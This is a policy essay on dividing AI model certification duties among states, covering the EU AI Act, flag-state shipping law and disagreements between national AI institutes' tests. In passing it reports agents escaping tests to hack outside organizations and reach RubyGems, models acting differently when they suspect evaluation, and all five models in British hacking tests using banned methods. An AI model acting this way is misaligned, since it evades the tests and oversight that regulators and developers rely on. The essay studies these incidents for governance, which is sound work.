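The AI Act does not expressly say whether it covers internal use. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that it often does, based on the Act's distinction between a model and a system. A model becomes a system when a developer adds what it needs to do useful work, such as an interface or access to tools. The Act covers systems that a company supplies "for own use in the Union". If Tallis gave engineers in a Dublin office an internal coding agent, it would arguably be putting a system into service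 in the EU. Under Recital 97, when a company puts into service a system built on its own model, the model counts as being on the market. Tallis would then have duties for the model even though it had never sold it.

The Act might apply even if the Dublin engineers never worked with the agent. It covers foreign systems whose output someone uses in the EU, so it could apply if colleagues in State A sent the agent's research results to Dublin. But if Tallis had no staff in the EU and sent no results there, the EU would have no claim under these arguments.

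Parts of the text also count against coverage. Article 2 applies the Act to models that a company places "on the market", and mentions "putting into service" only for systems. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo finds the case for coverage more persuasive but says the question remains open.

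Article 2 contains two research exemptions. Paragraph 6 exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Paragraph 8 exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

The word "sole" makes paragraph 6 fairly narrow. The exemption would probably cover a small model that Tallis trained to behave deceptively so that researchers could study deception, but probably not an internal agent that helps design Tallis's next commercial model, because the Act treats product-oriented research differently.

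To separate the two kinds of research, Pistillo looks to the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research partly by purpose and partly by scale. The research must take place under controlled conditions and use less than one tonne of a substance a year. Pistillo acknowledges that scale is an awkward test for AI. The Large Hadron Collider, for example, is enormous but is still a scientific instrument. Purpose can also be unclear, since a company may later use a discovery about how models work to train a better product.

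### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission may soon have to take a position on these exemptions. Its AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organizations during tests. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

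On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could begin that month or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had also asked whether the break-ins affected any organizations based in the EU. Publicly, it confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

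The Commission told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that its legal position is that the duty to assess and reduce risks covers a model's whole life, from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement. Some of its practice fits this view. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which would make little sense if every duty began at launch. Soares also reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software packages. The Commission evidently believes that developers must report at least some testing accidents.

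Other lawyers doubt that the Act goes that far. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around when a product enters the market. He added that experts have not agreed on what the AI Office may do while a company is still testing a model. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the research exemption puts such testing outside the office's powers.

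The Commission could reply that testing stopped being exempt once the agents reached real computers, because paragraph 8 does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The companies would answer that they had intended to run a simulation. The Act defines real-world testing as something a company sets out to do to gather data, so an accident fits the definition poorly.

The Commission's case would be much stronger if the companies already sold the models they were testing, because paragraph 8 protects only work done before a model reaches the market. Its case is weakest for a model that a company uses only for research and later discards. If the duties depended on an eventual sale, Tallis could cancel the launch after an accident and argue that the Act had never applied. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin raised a related problem with Soares: a company can tell the regulator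 that it has shut down one model and switched to another. He suggested that regulators could require measures such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company fixes the safety problem.

A weapons-assistance ban should avoid this dispute by stating that its duties begin during development, whether or not the company plans to sell the model. Even then, State D would need State A's help to examine a model that existed only on Tallis's internal network.

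### Withheld models, resellers and false locations

If Tallis sells its older models in State D but withholds the newest, D may lose its right to test the model it most needs to understand. The EU had this problem with Mythos in 2026. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access for months before Anthropic agreed in June to share the model. The AI Office can now demand access to models, but only where the Act applies, and it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that its developer keeps out of Europe.

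Withholding a model can also leave State D less safe. Defenders in other countries could use Tallis's model to find and repair flaws in their software, while D's banks and hospitals waited. Criminals who got access to the model elsewhere could look for the same flaws in D's systems. A regulator in D would have to weigh this risk against the danger of approving a model with weak safeguards.

State D could instead apply the duty to the company as a whole. If Tallis sold any AI product in D, it would have to let D examine all its frontier models, including those it did not sell there. This would preserve D's leverage as long as Tallis valued its other sales in D. But D would be claiming authority over a model with no direct link to its territory, and State A would probably object.

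Tallis may also reach customers in D through another company, for example by supplying the model to a firm in State C that builds an app with it and sells the app in the EU. The law firm Freshfields explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, Tallis would generally still be the model's provider. But if Tallis had clearly excluded use in the EU, the app maker would become the provider and take on the duties. That is fair to Tallis, but it makes a firm that may never have seen the training data responsible for the risks.

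Fewer rules apply to a business that only resells access to a model. The AI Act sets duties for importers and distributors, but Freshfields notes that these roles exist only for AI systems, not for general-purpose models. A weapons-assistance ban could require resellers to check that a model has State D's certificate and to identify their customers.

Some customers in D will hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, yet in February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. A ban on sales in D would keep out most ordinary customers but stop few people who were already planning a serious crime. Tallis could check identity documents before giving anyone access to the riskiest abilities, but this would be expensive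 and exclude some legitimate researchers.

### Open-weight downloads

Under the Commission's guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository is one way of placing it on the EU market. So if Tallis posts its weights online, it comes under the AI Act even if it earns nothing in Europe. Some open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duties in Article 53 and from appointing the representative required by Article 54, unless their model is among the most advanced.

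A developer can try to exclude Europe through its license. Meta did this in 2025 with Llama 4, an open-weight model that can process images. The license gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies with their main place of business there, though Europeans could still use products that others had built with the model. If a European startup ignored such a license and built the model into its own product, it could become the provider under the Commission's guidelines. The startup could test the model and add safeguards to its own service, but it couldn't recall copies that others had downloaded.

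Enforcement is hardest against a foreign developer with no office, assets or paying customers in the market state. The EU could fine such a company but might never collect the money. If the developer had published the model's weights, the EU could order websites in Europe to remove them, but people could still get them from foreign sites or from one another. A market state can block a closed model after discovering a problem, but an open-weight model has to be certified before its weights are first uploaded. Only a state with power over the developer can make the developer wait for certification.

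### Victims where nobody sold the model

For most products, buyers and victims live in the same country. If a toaster catches fire, it does its damage where it is used. A state that bans the toaster therefore protects its own people fairly well, even if neighboring states still allow its sale.

A ban on weapons assistance has to address harm that crosses borders. Suppose ten countries test Tallis's model, and nine refuse to certify it because its safeguards are weak. The tenth approves it, and a customer there uses it to grow a contagious pathogen that spreads to the other nine. Their refusals kept the model off their own markets but did not protect their people once a single country had approved it.

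An eleventh country, State E, may never have had the chance to decide whether to certify the model, perhaps because it was too poor to interest Tallis or because Tallis avoided its strict laws. E can prosecute the attacker if it catches him, and it may have a legal claim against Tallis based on effects on its territory. But with no sales to block, it could not make Tallis fix the safeguards before the attack. The moral argument for a market-state rule is that people exposed to harm should decide, but for weapons the rule gives that power to people whose business Tallis wants.

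A large market such as State D could help by refusing any model unless the developer applied the same weapons safeguards worldwide. Tallis could then no longer switch off a classifier for customers in countries with weaker laws. This would protect E as well as D, and D would have good reason to want that, since a pathogen released in E could reach D. But D would be deciding, without E's consent, what people in E may ask an AI model. It would also need reliable evidence from States A and C that Tallis was keeping the safeguards on abroad.

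## Dividing the duty among several states

Even a large market state would depend on States A and C for evidence, so governments could share the work of certification instead of leaving it all to one state. Knowing where each simple rule fails helps show how they might divide it.

### Six cases

The table applies the four rules to six cases, with States A to D in the same roles as before. Tallis hosts its model only in C and sells it in D and several other countries, except where a case changes this. Each cell gives the number of states responsible for certifying the model.

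| Case | Home-state rule | Training-state rule | Hosting-state rule | Market-state rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallis never releases the model | One (A) | One (B) | None, unless staff count as users | None, unless use by staff counts |
| Tallis publishes the weights | One (A) | One (B) | Several: wherever someone runs a copy | Several: wherever people can download it |
| Tallis moves from A to State F | One (F) afterward; none or two during the move | One (B) | One (C) | Several |
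| Tallis splits the training among three states | One (A) | Three, or none if each counts only its own computing | One (C) | Several |
| A firm in D modifies the model and sells its own version | One (D), or none for the changes if only Tallis counts as the developer | One, or none if the retraining is too small to count | One: wherever the firm runs it | Several |
| A refuses to test | None in practice | One (B) | One (C) | Several |

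The training-state and hosting-state rules each make a single state responsible in four cases, one more than the home-state rule. But that state may be badly placed to carry out the duty. If A refuses to test, the training-state rule still makes B responsible, although B's officials know little more than which chips Tallis used and how much electricity they drew. The market-state rule makes several states responsible in five cases. Tallis might then face the same test a dozen times, or every government might wait for another to run it.

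The effect of a refusal depends on its form. If A issues no certificates and the treaty forbids the sale of uncertified models, Tallis loses its foreign customers and will soon press A's government to hire testers. That pressure disappears if Tallis only uses the model internally. It also disappears if A certifies every model without examining it, in which case other states have to accept worthless certificates.

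### A state for each stage

One way to combine the rules is to assign each stage of a model's life to the state best able to observe it. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a staged system for the United States, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration approves new types of aircraft. A developer would need authorization before training a model above a high computing threshold. The developer would have to describe the model, the schedule, its safety and security measures, and how it expected the model's abilities to grow.

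During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would set the conditions under which the developer could offer it and the safety measures that had to continue afterward.

A single American regulator would handle every stage. Under a treaty, several states could divide the stages among themselves, but each would depend on information from the others.

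| Stage | Who does what | What they must pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | A authorizes the run; B checks the site | A gives B the planned size and dates; B tells A who rents the chips |
| During training | B measures the computing; A settles the requirements and experiments | B reports the total and any run that Tallis did not declare |
| Testing | A tests the model and decides | A sends C and D its decision, a summary of the evidence and a fingerprint of the approved version |
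| Running the service | C checks which version is on the servers | C tells A about unapproved versions or missing safeguards |
| Use | D watches for misuse and modified versions | D reports incidents and ways around the safeguards to A and C |

The fingerprint would be a short code calculated from the model's weights, and any change to the weights would change the code. C could compare the code for the model on its servers with the one on A's certificate. Developers often compress a model to run it more cheaply, which also changes the code, so Tallis would have to register every version it used.

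A could not share all its evidence with every market state, because the most useful evidence of a dangerous ability may be a transcript in which the model explains how to make a nerve agent. Market states could receive the scores and a description of the tests, while a few cleared specialists read the transcripts on A's premises.

This arrangement makes split training easier to manage, because the three training states only have to report their figures to A. D would be responsible for the firm that modifies Tallis's model there, provided the treaty treats a significant modification as a new model. A model that Tallis never releases would still go through the stages before release, although *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, including deployment inside the company, among the main difficulties of enforcement.

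Stages also overlap. Tallis may be training one version while State A tests another and customers use a third, so the states would constantly exchange information. One of them should keep the complete file, since BCCI's managers hid losses by ensuring that nobody had a complete file. A is the natural choice, but then a refusal by A would disable the whole system.

### A fallback if the home state fails

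A treaty could instead assign the duty to the home state first and pass it to another state if the home state fails to carry it out. International criminal law has a similar rule. The International Criminal Court may take a case that a state is already handling only if that state is unwilling or genuinely unable to investigate or prosecute it.

Lawyers can argue for years about whether a government is unwilling. A deadline would be simpler for AI models. If A had not decided within, say, 60 days of receiving the finished model, the duty would pass to the next state. A deadline would not stop a government from quickly approving every model, so other states would also need a right to ask for the evidence behind a certificate. The certificate would lapse if A did not supply it.

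The treaty should also specify which state comes next, so that the other parties don't leave the work to one another. It could be the market state where Tallis earns the most, among those with an institute able to test the model, because Tallis would have a strong reason to cooperate with that state. If the model has no customers, the duty could pass to the training state, with testers borrowed from elsewhere.

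The hardest part is giving the fallback state access. A could order Tallis not to cooperate, or merely ask, as the US government did in September to keep new models from British testers. Tallis could be required to deposit its test records abroad during development, and the fallback state could open them only if A failed. Depositing the model itself would create another copy that could be stolen. If A also blocked remote testing, the fallback state could only declare the model uncertified, and the other parties would have to keep it off their markets.

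The rule could also tempt A to save money by letting another government do the testing. Charging Tallis or A a fee for each fallback test would reduce that temptation. A government that lacks specialists should be treated differently from one that protects its national champion. The treaty could offer help to a government without specialists before letting another government do its testing.

### Flag states and port states

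Shipping already combines a home-state certificate with checks by other governments. A merchant ship has the nationality of the country where it is registered, known as its flag state. Article 94 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) requires the flag state to exercise effective control over its ships and to have a qualified surveyor examine each one before registration and at intervals afterward. Article 217 requires other states to give the flag state's certificates under international pollution rules the same force as their own, unless there are "clear grounds" for believing that a ship's condition does not substantially match its papers.

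When a foreign ship enters a port, the port state can inspect it. *The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2025* (2025), a British government notice, describes the procedure. The inspector checks the certificates and looks over the ship, from the bridge to the galley, and inspects it more closely if something seems wrong. If the defects are clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment, Britain detains the ship until the owner has dealt with the danger. Officials must immediately send the flag state a written report.

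A weapons-assistance ban could use a similar test. State D would accept A's certificate unless it had clear grounds for doubt, such as a working method of bypassing the safeguards or a fingerprint that did not match. If it had such grounds, it would do its own examination of the model and send A the findings.

### The genuine link and flags of convenience

The convention also requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define the term. In 1956 the UN's International Law Commission proposed the link as a condition for other states to recognize a ship's nationality. Governments dropped that wording two years later.

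In the *Saiga (No. 2)* case of 1999, Guinea argued before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that it did not have to recognize a ship's registration in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, because there was no genuine link between the ship and that state. The tribunal disagreed. In the *Virginia G* case of 2014, it explained that the genuine link requirement is a duty to control a ship effectively after registering it, not a condition that a state must meet before granting its flag.

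The tribunal has not yet decided what happens if a flag state is unable or unwilling to exercise that control, according to its president, Heidar (2026), in *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping*. *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025) argues that other states may refuse to recognize the flag of an unwilling state. The ship would keep its nationality, but its flag state could no longer claim exclusive authority over it. Governments drafting an AI treaty should settle the equivalent question in advance, because Tallis could release several models while a court considered it.

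More than 70 percent of the world's merchant fleet, measured by carrying capacity, sails under flags of convenience. The registries that grant these flags are also called open registries because they accept foreign-owned ships. They have a poor reputation, but Cavalcanti de Mello Filho notes that Liberia and the Marshall Islands run respected ones, which rely on specialist firms called classification societies to survey the ships and can strike a substandard ship off the register.

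Gabon is a less reassuring example. In 2018 it authorized a company in the United Arab Emirates to run its ship registry, which by 2024 was the fastest-growing in the world by tonnage. The growth came from the "dark fleet", ships that evade sanctions or safety rules, many of them old tankers. Comoros, which had also attracted such ships, took the power to issue certificates back from private operators.

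A small state could perhaps certify a developer competently by hiring testers. It would also need to be willing to reject a developer that was paying for certification, and other governments would need some way to tell whether it was.

### Targeting ships by their flag's record

European and Canadian port authorities keep a public record of how each flag's ships perform. They work together under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), which has 28 members, including Russia, whose membership is suspended. A computer gives every visiting ship a risk profile based on its type, age, flag, operator, classification society and recent defects. According to the British notice, high-risk ships are due for inspection after six months, standard-risk ships after 12 and low-risk ships after 36.

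According to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and detained ships 688 times. The detention rate was 4.18 percent, up from 4.03 percent the year before and well above its level before the pandemic. The members also banned 19 ships from their ports.

The flag lists cover three years of inspections. A flag goes on the black list if its detentions exceed a limit that depends on its number of inspections, *N*:

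0.07*N* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × *N*)

The 7 percent is the detention rate the members are willing to tolerate, and the last term allows for bad luck. Cameroon had 138 inspections, which gives a limit of 15 detentions, but it had 44. A similar formula with the allowance subtracted sets the limit for the white list, and flags between the two limits are grey.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate | List |
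|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 245 | 19 | 7.8% | Grey |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

These figures support the claim that an open registry can be careful. But the ships inspected are not a representative sample of each fleet, because inspectors more often choose ships they already distrust.

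The method would work badly for frontier AI because there are too few models. The Paris MoU does not rank a flag with fewer than 30 inspections in three years, and most home states would never certify 30 frontier models. The formula also allows a high detention rate when there are few inspections. Inspectors detained Tunisian ships five times in 31 inspections, and Tunisia stayed off the black list. No government would be comfortable with a certifier if one in six of the models it approved were dangerous. AI inspectors would do better to keep a record for each developer and audit the home state's testing office directly.

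Other parts of the system would transfer more easily. A ship banned from Paris MoU ports stays banned if it changes its flag or owner, and a treaty could likewise keep restrictions on Tallis's model in force after the company moved to State F. The memorandum also requires port authorities to give "no more favourable treatment" to ships from flag states that have not joined a convention (Officiële Bekendmakingen, 1996). If State F stayed out of a weapons-assistance ban, the parties could similarly require its models to undergo the same tests as their own.

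The members share the work as well as the results. Each must carry out a set number of inspections a year, which the Council of the EU calls its "fair share". Market states could divide spot checks of AI models in the same way, so that Tallis dealt with one or two foreign teams a year and the smaller institutes gained experience.

### Ships and copies

Port inspection works because a ship is in one place at a time and has to dock to earn money, so detaining it stops it from operating. If State D "detains" Tallis's model, the copies in other countries keep running, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can ignore the order. D also cannot be sure that the version it examined is the one Tallis offers elsewhere unless other governments check the fingerprint.

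Some ships escape inspection by staying out of port. The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships pass along its members' coasts without calling at their ports. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho cites an estimate by the insurer Allianz that the dark fleet has about 600 tankers, roughly 17 percent of the world total. Similarly, a model that Tallis uses only internally, or withholds from strict markets, would escape port-style inspection.

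AI has some advantages over shipping. Several institutes can test the same model at once, without the cargo delays that ship inspections can cause. When Tallis repairs a safeguard on a model it hosts, it can update every copy within hours, whereas a shipping company has to fix the fire doors on each vessel separately.

Forgery should also be easier to prevent. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) reports that more ships are sailing with fraudulent registrations and certificates, and that the MoU's members are writing guidance on handling them. A digitally signed certificate that contained the model's fingerprint would be very hard to fake.

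Some models would still have no known home state, for example if somebody posted the weights anonymously. A ship with a fraudulent registration is legally stateless, and any state may enforce its laws against it. A similar rule for anonymous models would let any government act without waiting for a home state that might not exist, though it would not recover copies already distributed.

### Whether developers move to escape safety rules

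Shipowners chose flags of convenience partly for lower taxes and lighter regulation. Economists and lawyers call this regulatory arbitrage, in which a company moves an activity to a state with easier rules but keeps serving its old customers. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, describe it as a game in three steps. A government regulates what happens on its territory. Companies then comply, leave the market or move the activity abroad. If they move it, the government can accept this or extend its law to conduct in other countries.

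Moving is easiest for digital products. Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defense in copyright law, and then offered the service in Europe too. But governments can respond by changing the law. After an American appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI access to emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American investigators with a warrant obtain a US company's data wherever the company stores it. State A could pass a similar law to reach test records that Tallis stored in State C.

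A country can also profit from attracting companies. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which drew technology firms with low taxes and light regulation while other EU countries bore some of the costs. State F might offer Tallis quick certificates in return for a few thousand well-paid jobs. If the model then helped someone make a pathogen, most of the victims would probably live outside State F.

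Even so, the three scholars consider this kind of evasion "relatively rare", partly because companies know that governments can extend their laws. They expect AI rules to remain fragmented, with occasional cooperation. They think broad agreement would become more likely if governments came to see AI as a threat that justified safeguards like those for nuclear weapons. A weapons-assistance ban would require such agreement, at least on a narrow set of dangers.

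The evidence that AI developers choose their locations to avoid safety rules is thin. Lancieri and colleagues point out that companies may have an incentive to train outside the EU, because European copyright law may not cover training elsewhere. But an incentive doesn't show that any company moved, and this one concerns copyright rather than safety. Lancieri and colleagues also mention that Apple and Meta kept new models out of Europe, citing its unpredictable regulation, but those companies gave up customers, at least for a time, without moving any laboratories. The Chinese developers who train in Southeast Asia did move their computing in response to a law, but they did so to get access to American chips.

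Companies have threatened to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might pull out of Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to do so. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that California's SB 1047, which never became law, would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, replied that it would apply to any company doing business in California, so companies could not avoid it by moving.

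It is too early to conclude much from developers' behavior, because California's SB 53 and the EU's powers over model developers are both less than a year old. Both can also apply to companies based elsewhere, so developers have much less reason to move. A pure home-state rule would give them that reason again, because every other country would have to accept the new home state's certificate. However, a large developer could not move as easily as a shipowner can change flags.

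## Duplicate, divergent and incompatible national requirements

If other countries don't have to accept the home state's certificate, several governments may test and regulate Tallis's model at the same time. CEPA warns that competing national standards could leave companies with a patchwork of overlapping tests. The overlap can cause different kinds of problems, and a treaty that solves one kind may not help with another.

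### Repeated tests, opposite verdicts and contradictory orders

Duplication means that two governments run much the same test on the same model. In July 2026 both the American and the British institutes published results on the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rated it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reached the same conclusion on short, narrow tasks, but rated GLM-5.2 a little lower, level with Opus 4.5, on simulated attacks against whole networks.

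Computing is a small part of the cost of such tests. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at a network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2. The testers' time costs more, because the most thorough tests can take several weeks, according to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Two governments can avoid duplicating this work if one uses the other's results or if they test together, as the American and British institutes did with Moonshot's Kimi K3, also in July.

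Divergent requirements are harder to deal with than duplicate ones. Suppose State A passes Tallis's model and State D fails it. Tallis can still obey both governments by staying out of D's market or by adding safeguards until D is satisfied. But sending D the results from A won't help if D has already read them and disagrees. The two governments have to find out whether they use different tests or only different pass marks, and then settle whose verdict applies where. No two governments have yet issued opposite certificates for a model, but government institutes have ranked the same model differently.

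Two orders are incompatible if Tallis cannot obey both. State D might demand to examine an unreleased model that State A has forbidden Tallis to show to foreigners. Anthropic came fairly close to facing incompatible orders in 2026. The American order that barred foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos ended on June 30, and the European Commission's power to demand access to models began on August 2. If the order had lasted five weeks longer, the Commission could have demanded access that American law prohibited. The September request to keep new models from British testers created no such conflict, because Britain's institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model.

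Better testing cannot resolve a contradiction of this kind. One government has to give way, and Tallis needs to know in advance which one.

### Three joint exercises

The international network of AI institutes has run joint exercises to learn why testers get different results. The scores are out of date because newer models are far more capable than those tested, but the reasons for the differences still matter.

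In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that on a set of school mathematics problems, the American institute scored the model at 96.4 percent, the British at 94.8 and the Singaporean at 89.9. The three teams shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent.

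A second gap arose because the institutes gave Llama different amounts of help, not because any of them made a mistake. They ran a reading test that includes questions the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model would invent something. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent time refining its instructions, and it measured a score of 82.7. Singapore measured 77.5 and Britain 73.3, both with basic instructions.

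The second exercise, in early 2025, tested whether safeguards hold in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The American institute did not take part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Singapore ran the tests in every language, Japan and Australia repeated some of them, and each participating institute graded answers in the languages its staff knew. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

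Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. In Cantonese, Malay, Telugu and some other languages, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions, so a hurried grader might stop at the warning. The human graders also occasionally changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. If State A tested Tallis's model only in English and State D tested it in Telugu, they could reach opposite verdicts without either making an error.

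The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain took part, again without the United States. One part covered fraud and leaks of private information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Humans and two AI models graded the agents' behavior. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one AI grader's judgments differed from the humans' in about 23 percent of cases and the other's in about 28 percent. In most languages the AI graders were too lenient, so a government that relied on them would tend to pass more models than one that used human graders.

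In the other part, British, European and Australian testers gave two open models a series of hacking puzzles and changed one setting at a time. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that most settings made little difference. Rewording the instructions or taking away a software tool had no significant effect on success, and doubling the amount of text an agent could use produced almost no extra solutions. The choice of puzzles mattered most. One of the two models also did worse when the testers made its answers more random. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E, but UK AISI's summary identifies it as Model F. A foreign government deciding whether to trust a test has reason to ask for the full records.

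Luck also played a large part. The testers gave each model ten attempts at every puzzle. In the easier of the two puzzle sets, one model solved 57 percent of the puzzles on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so with 49 percent. A certifier that allowed only one attempt would have concluded that the models lacked abilities they sometimes showed.

### American and British tests before release

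The American and British institutes also tested two closed models together before their release in late 2024. They worked in parallel, each with its own tasks, and compared the new model with older ones. The table gives their main results on hacking, from US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and from the report on OpenAI's o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). (US AISI was the American institute's earlier name.)

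| Model | Institute and tasks | New model solved | Best older model solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | US: 40 public challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | UK: tasks for a cybersecurity apprentice | 36% | 29% |
| o1 | US: 40 public challenges | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | UK: tasks for a technical non-expert | 79% | 90% |
| o1 | UK: tasks for a cybersecurity apprentice | 46% | 46% |

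The American institute rated Claude slightly behind the best older model, while the British institute rated it ahead. For o1, the American institute found an advance and the British institute found none. Treating one institute as stricter than the other therefore would not reconcile their results.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The American gap for Claude is one challenge out of 40, and the institutes warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. Most of the British tasks were private, so the two teams were partly measuring different skills. Neither institute gave a verdict, and the o1 report states that nobody should take its findings as a sign that the model is safe or fit for release. But if a treaty had required governments to give extra scrutiny to any model that hacked better than its predecessors, the two countries would have disagreed about both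 models.

### Why competent testers disagree

Testers may not all be testing the same version of a model. The American and British institutes tested an early version of o1 that had trouble using software tools and lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version. CAISI ran a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers and cautioned that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the two institutes could run only a small selection of tests because of how Moonshot's model was hosted. Access to a closed model depends on its developer, and sometimes on the developer's government. CEPA reports that when Anthropic first held back Mythos, Britain's institute was the only non-American body that got access to judge its safety.

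National certifiers may also disagree about whether to test a model with its safeguards on. CAISI switched off American models' outer safeguards, such as classifiers, to measure the models' maximum capabilities, and switched them back on to test the safeguards themselves. Both approaches make sense, but a hosted model could easily fail a certifier that tests without safeguards and pass one that tests with them. For an open-weight model, the test without safeguards is more informative because anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

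Test results also depend on the form of the request. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking questions that CAISI asked, but it never refused when given ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. A certifier that only asked questions would have judged the safeguards fairly good.

Some testers put more effort than others into elicitation, the work of bringing out what a model can do. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores in CAISI's tests were 5 to 10 percent lower without the instructions that Z.ai recommends. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. Underestimating a model is the more worrying mistake for a weapons-assistance ban, because a determined attacker may spend months on what a tester tried for a week.

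A government with secret information can write better tests of a model but can't show them to everyone. To judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, for example, a tester needs to know which steps amateurs usually fail at, and some of the best information on that comes from intelligence services and old weapons programs. UK AISI says that working out detailed paths to harm often requires highly sensitive information. It didn't publish its biology findings from the joint test of Claude.

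*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to disclose enough for others to understand and trust their results. According to AISI, the Canadian institute would still withhold weapons-related test data and details of how to defeat safeguards. Withholding these is sensible, but it means State A might fail Tallis's model for reasons that State D is not allowed to check.

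Governments with identical evidence may still choose different thresholds. In their joint test of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI gave the model ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the whole attack once. K3 would fail in State A if that state rejects any model that ever succeeds, but pass in State D if that state rejects only models that succeed at least half the time. The institutes point out that the network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so a third government might decide that success there proves little about real companies.

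Thresholds can also turn small differences in measurement into opposite verdicts. On ExploitBench, a public test of building attacks on browser software, GLM-5.2 scored about 21 percent in CAISI's assessment and 24 percent in the joint assessment of K3. With a limit of 22 percent, GLM-5.2 would have passed the first assessment and failed the second.

Finally, a model may behave differently if something suggests that it is being tested. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide that NAAIMES completed in July 2026, advises evaluators to report any case in which a model writes that it thinks it is being evaluated. A model may also recognize a test without writing that it has, and researchers don't yet have a good way to measure this. If State A's tests look artificial and State D's look like ordinary work, the model might appear safer in A.

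The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in a set of British hacking tests used methods the rules had banned. One certifier might count such a solution as evidence of a dangerous ability, because a criminal wouldn't care about the rules, while another might discard it because the model never solved the intended problem.

### What the network's guide settles

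The guide deals with several of these causes. It tells evaluators to record whether the safeguards were on, who was hosting the model and which settings they used. They should tune their instructions on one set of tasks and report the score on another, to avoid overfitting to the test. They should always score answers in the same way, but they may adapt their instructions to each model, because a prompt that suits one model can hide the abilities of another.

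If State A and State D both followed this advice, they could probably explain most differences between their scores, but they might still not agree on a certificate. NAAIMES limits the guide to tests that software can grade automatically. The guide excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether a model helps people do a task better than an internet search would, and advice on how to interpret the results. A weapons-assistance certificate would depend heavily on all of these. According to AISI, the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

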